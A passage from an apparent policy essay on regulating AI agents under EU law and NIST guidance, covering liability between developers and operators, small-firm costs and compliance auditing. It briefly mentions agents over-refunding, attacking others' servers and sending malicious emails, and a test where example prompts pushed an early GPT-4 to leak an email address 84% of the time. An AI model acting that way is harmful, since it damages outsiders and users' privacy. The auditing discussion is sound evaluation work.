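Voluntary standards can also become compulsory in practice. According to the National Law Review, NIST usually publishes guidance first, then customers come to expect it, regulators refer to it, and lawyers in negligence cases cite it as the standard of reasonable care. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published as voluntary guidance in January 2023, appeared in executive orders, state laws and procurement requirements within 18 months. This route lets people try a rule before it binds anyone, but it is slow and uneven, and a negligence case begins only after someone has been harmed.

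Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security company Cobalt, told SiliconANGLE that standards "alone will not prevent abuse" and that companies also need continuous testing and simulated attacks, which Cobalt sells. His point also applies to binding rules, because a company can comply with either on paper.

The choice between voluntary and binding rules should probably depend on who suffers the harm. If the inbox agent refunds too much money, the company bears the loss and already has good reason to set a limit, so advice may be enough. If an agent breaks into a stranger's servers, most of the damage falls on someone who had no say in how the operator ran the agent. The operator saves money by taking fewer precautions, and the victim has no contract through which to demand more. Binding duties are therefore easiest to justify for isolation, incident reports and preserving evidence,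 which mainly protect outsiders. The EU's current rules do not quite follow this principle. They already require interactive systems to disclose that they are AI, but they may not cover a developer whose unreleased agents attack another company.

### What counts as an agent, and who is responsible for it

A law written specifically for agents would need to define them, and the R Street Institute notes that no universally accepted definition exists. The AI Act avoids this problem by defining an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. This definition covers both the inbox agent and a program that only recommends films. The Act sorts systems mainly by what they are for, with little regard to how freely they can act.

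Sorting AI systems by purpose works badly for an agent that can do many kinds of tasks. The same agent might book meetings and rank job applicants. If its developer states that it is not intended for recruitment and an operator uses it for that anyway, the Act can treat the operator as the provider, with all the provider's duties. That discourages careless use, but the operator may be unable to carry out those duties because it can't inspect or change the model. Defining the law's scope by features, such as the ability to move money, would work better, but the list would need regular updates as agents gained new abilities.

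Each duty should fall on whoever can carry it out at the lowest cost. Only the developer can train the model to resist prompt injections, and it is also best placed to supply safe defaults. The operator decides which mailboxes and payment systems the agent can reach, so it should be responsible for permissions and approvals. If a developer ships a refund tool without a limit and the operator never adds one, both have contributed to any resulting loss.

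Existing laws roughly divide responsibility between makers and operators. The Cyber Resilience Act binds the maker, and NIS2 binds the operator. The AI Act divides duties between providers and "deployers", its word for operators, but doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Someone who runs OpenClaw for personal use therefore has no duties as a deployer, even if the agent starts sending malicious emails. The exclusion is sensible because few private users could audit an agent, but it makes the developer's defaults more important.

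The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data caused by a defective product, without proving that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law and would usually have to prove that the operator was at fault. A duty to preserve and share logs would make fault much easier to prove.

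### Costs for small firms

Many security costs are about the same for a small firm as for a large one. If an independent test of an agent cost €20,000, for example, that would be 2% of yearly sales for a firm with sales of €1 million and 0.002% for one with sales of €1 billion. The small firm may do without the agent or use it without telling anyone, and secret use would be worse than having no rule.

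NIS2 exempts most small firms. The AI Act instead gives them lighter treatment, and the 2026 amendment extended some of its concessions to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick, these firms are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The amendment also softened a duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

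A firm's size is a poor guide to the damage its agent can do. A firm of three people can run an agent with access to thousands of customers' accounts. Linking the strictest duties to what an agent can reach would be fairer, and giving developers more of the work would reduce costs. If a developer spends €1 million on safe defaults and independent tests for an agent with 10,000 business customers, the cost is €100 per customer. Each customer would then have to check only the settings it changed. Developers would probably pass the cost on in their prices, but €100 is far less than €20,000.

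### Whether anyone can test compliance

Regulators can enforce a duty only if someone can tell whether a company has met it. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work at the AI auditing firm Eticas, complain in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that laws require qualities such as accuracy and robustness but offer little guidance on how to measure them. They count at least 74 published taxonomies of AI risks, almost all of which only name the risks. They also point out that the major regulations predate the widespread use of agents.

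In their worked example, Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a model on leaking personal data, a risk they link to seven frameworks, including the AI Act. They use published results on how often an early version of GPT-4 revealed an email address that someone had entered earlier. It never did so when simply asked, but the rate rose to 51% after testers showed it one example of a model disclosing such data, and to 84% after three examples. The average of the three results, 45%, hides both the good result and the very bad one. They base the grade on the worst result and give the model an E, the lowest mark.

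The example shows that an auditor can turn a vague duty into a repeatable test, but the test's thresholds depend on judgement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assign their highest severity when a model reveals data from the current conversation at least 60% of the time, but at least 30% for data it memorised in training, because users are less aware of that exposure. Another auditor could reasonably choose 10% for both. Eticas publishes its thresholds for this example but keeps most of the others private, so a company could not check in advance whether it would pass. If a regulator relied on such grades, it would have to publish the thresholds and take responsibility for them.

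The test also measured only what a model wrote. For an agent, the result would also depend on the harness and permissions. A model that leaks an email address in 84% of trials does less harm if the harness lets it send messages only to the address's owner. An assessor therefore has to test the agent as the operator has set it up, and a developer's certificate can cover only part of that assessment.

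European law leaves companies to check much of their own compliance. The Cyber Resilience Act lets most manufacturers assess their own products, and the AI Act lets most providers do the same for systems that are high-risk because of their use. This keeps costs down, but regulators will often discover a false or careless assessment only after an incident.

The AI Act also addresses the problem of certificates going out of date. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing the model would often qualify. It is less clear whether giving a recruitment agent access to one more database would. Standards could resolve this by listing changes that always require a new assessment, such as adding a tool that lets the agent send data outside the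 company or make decisions that a person used to approve.
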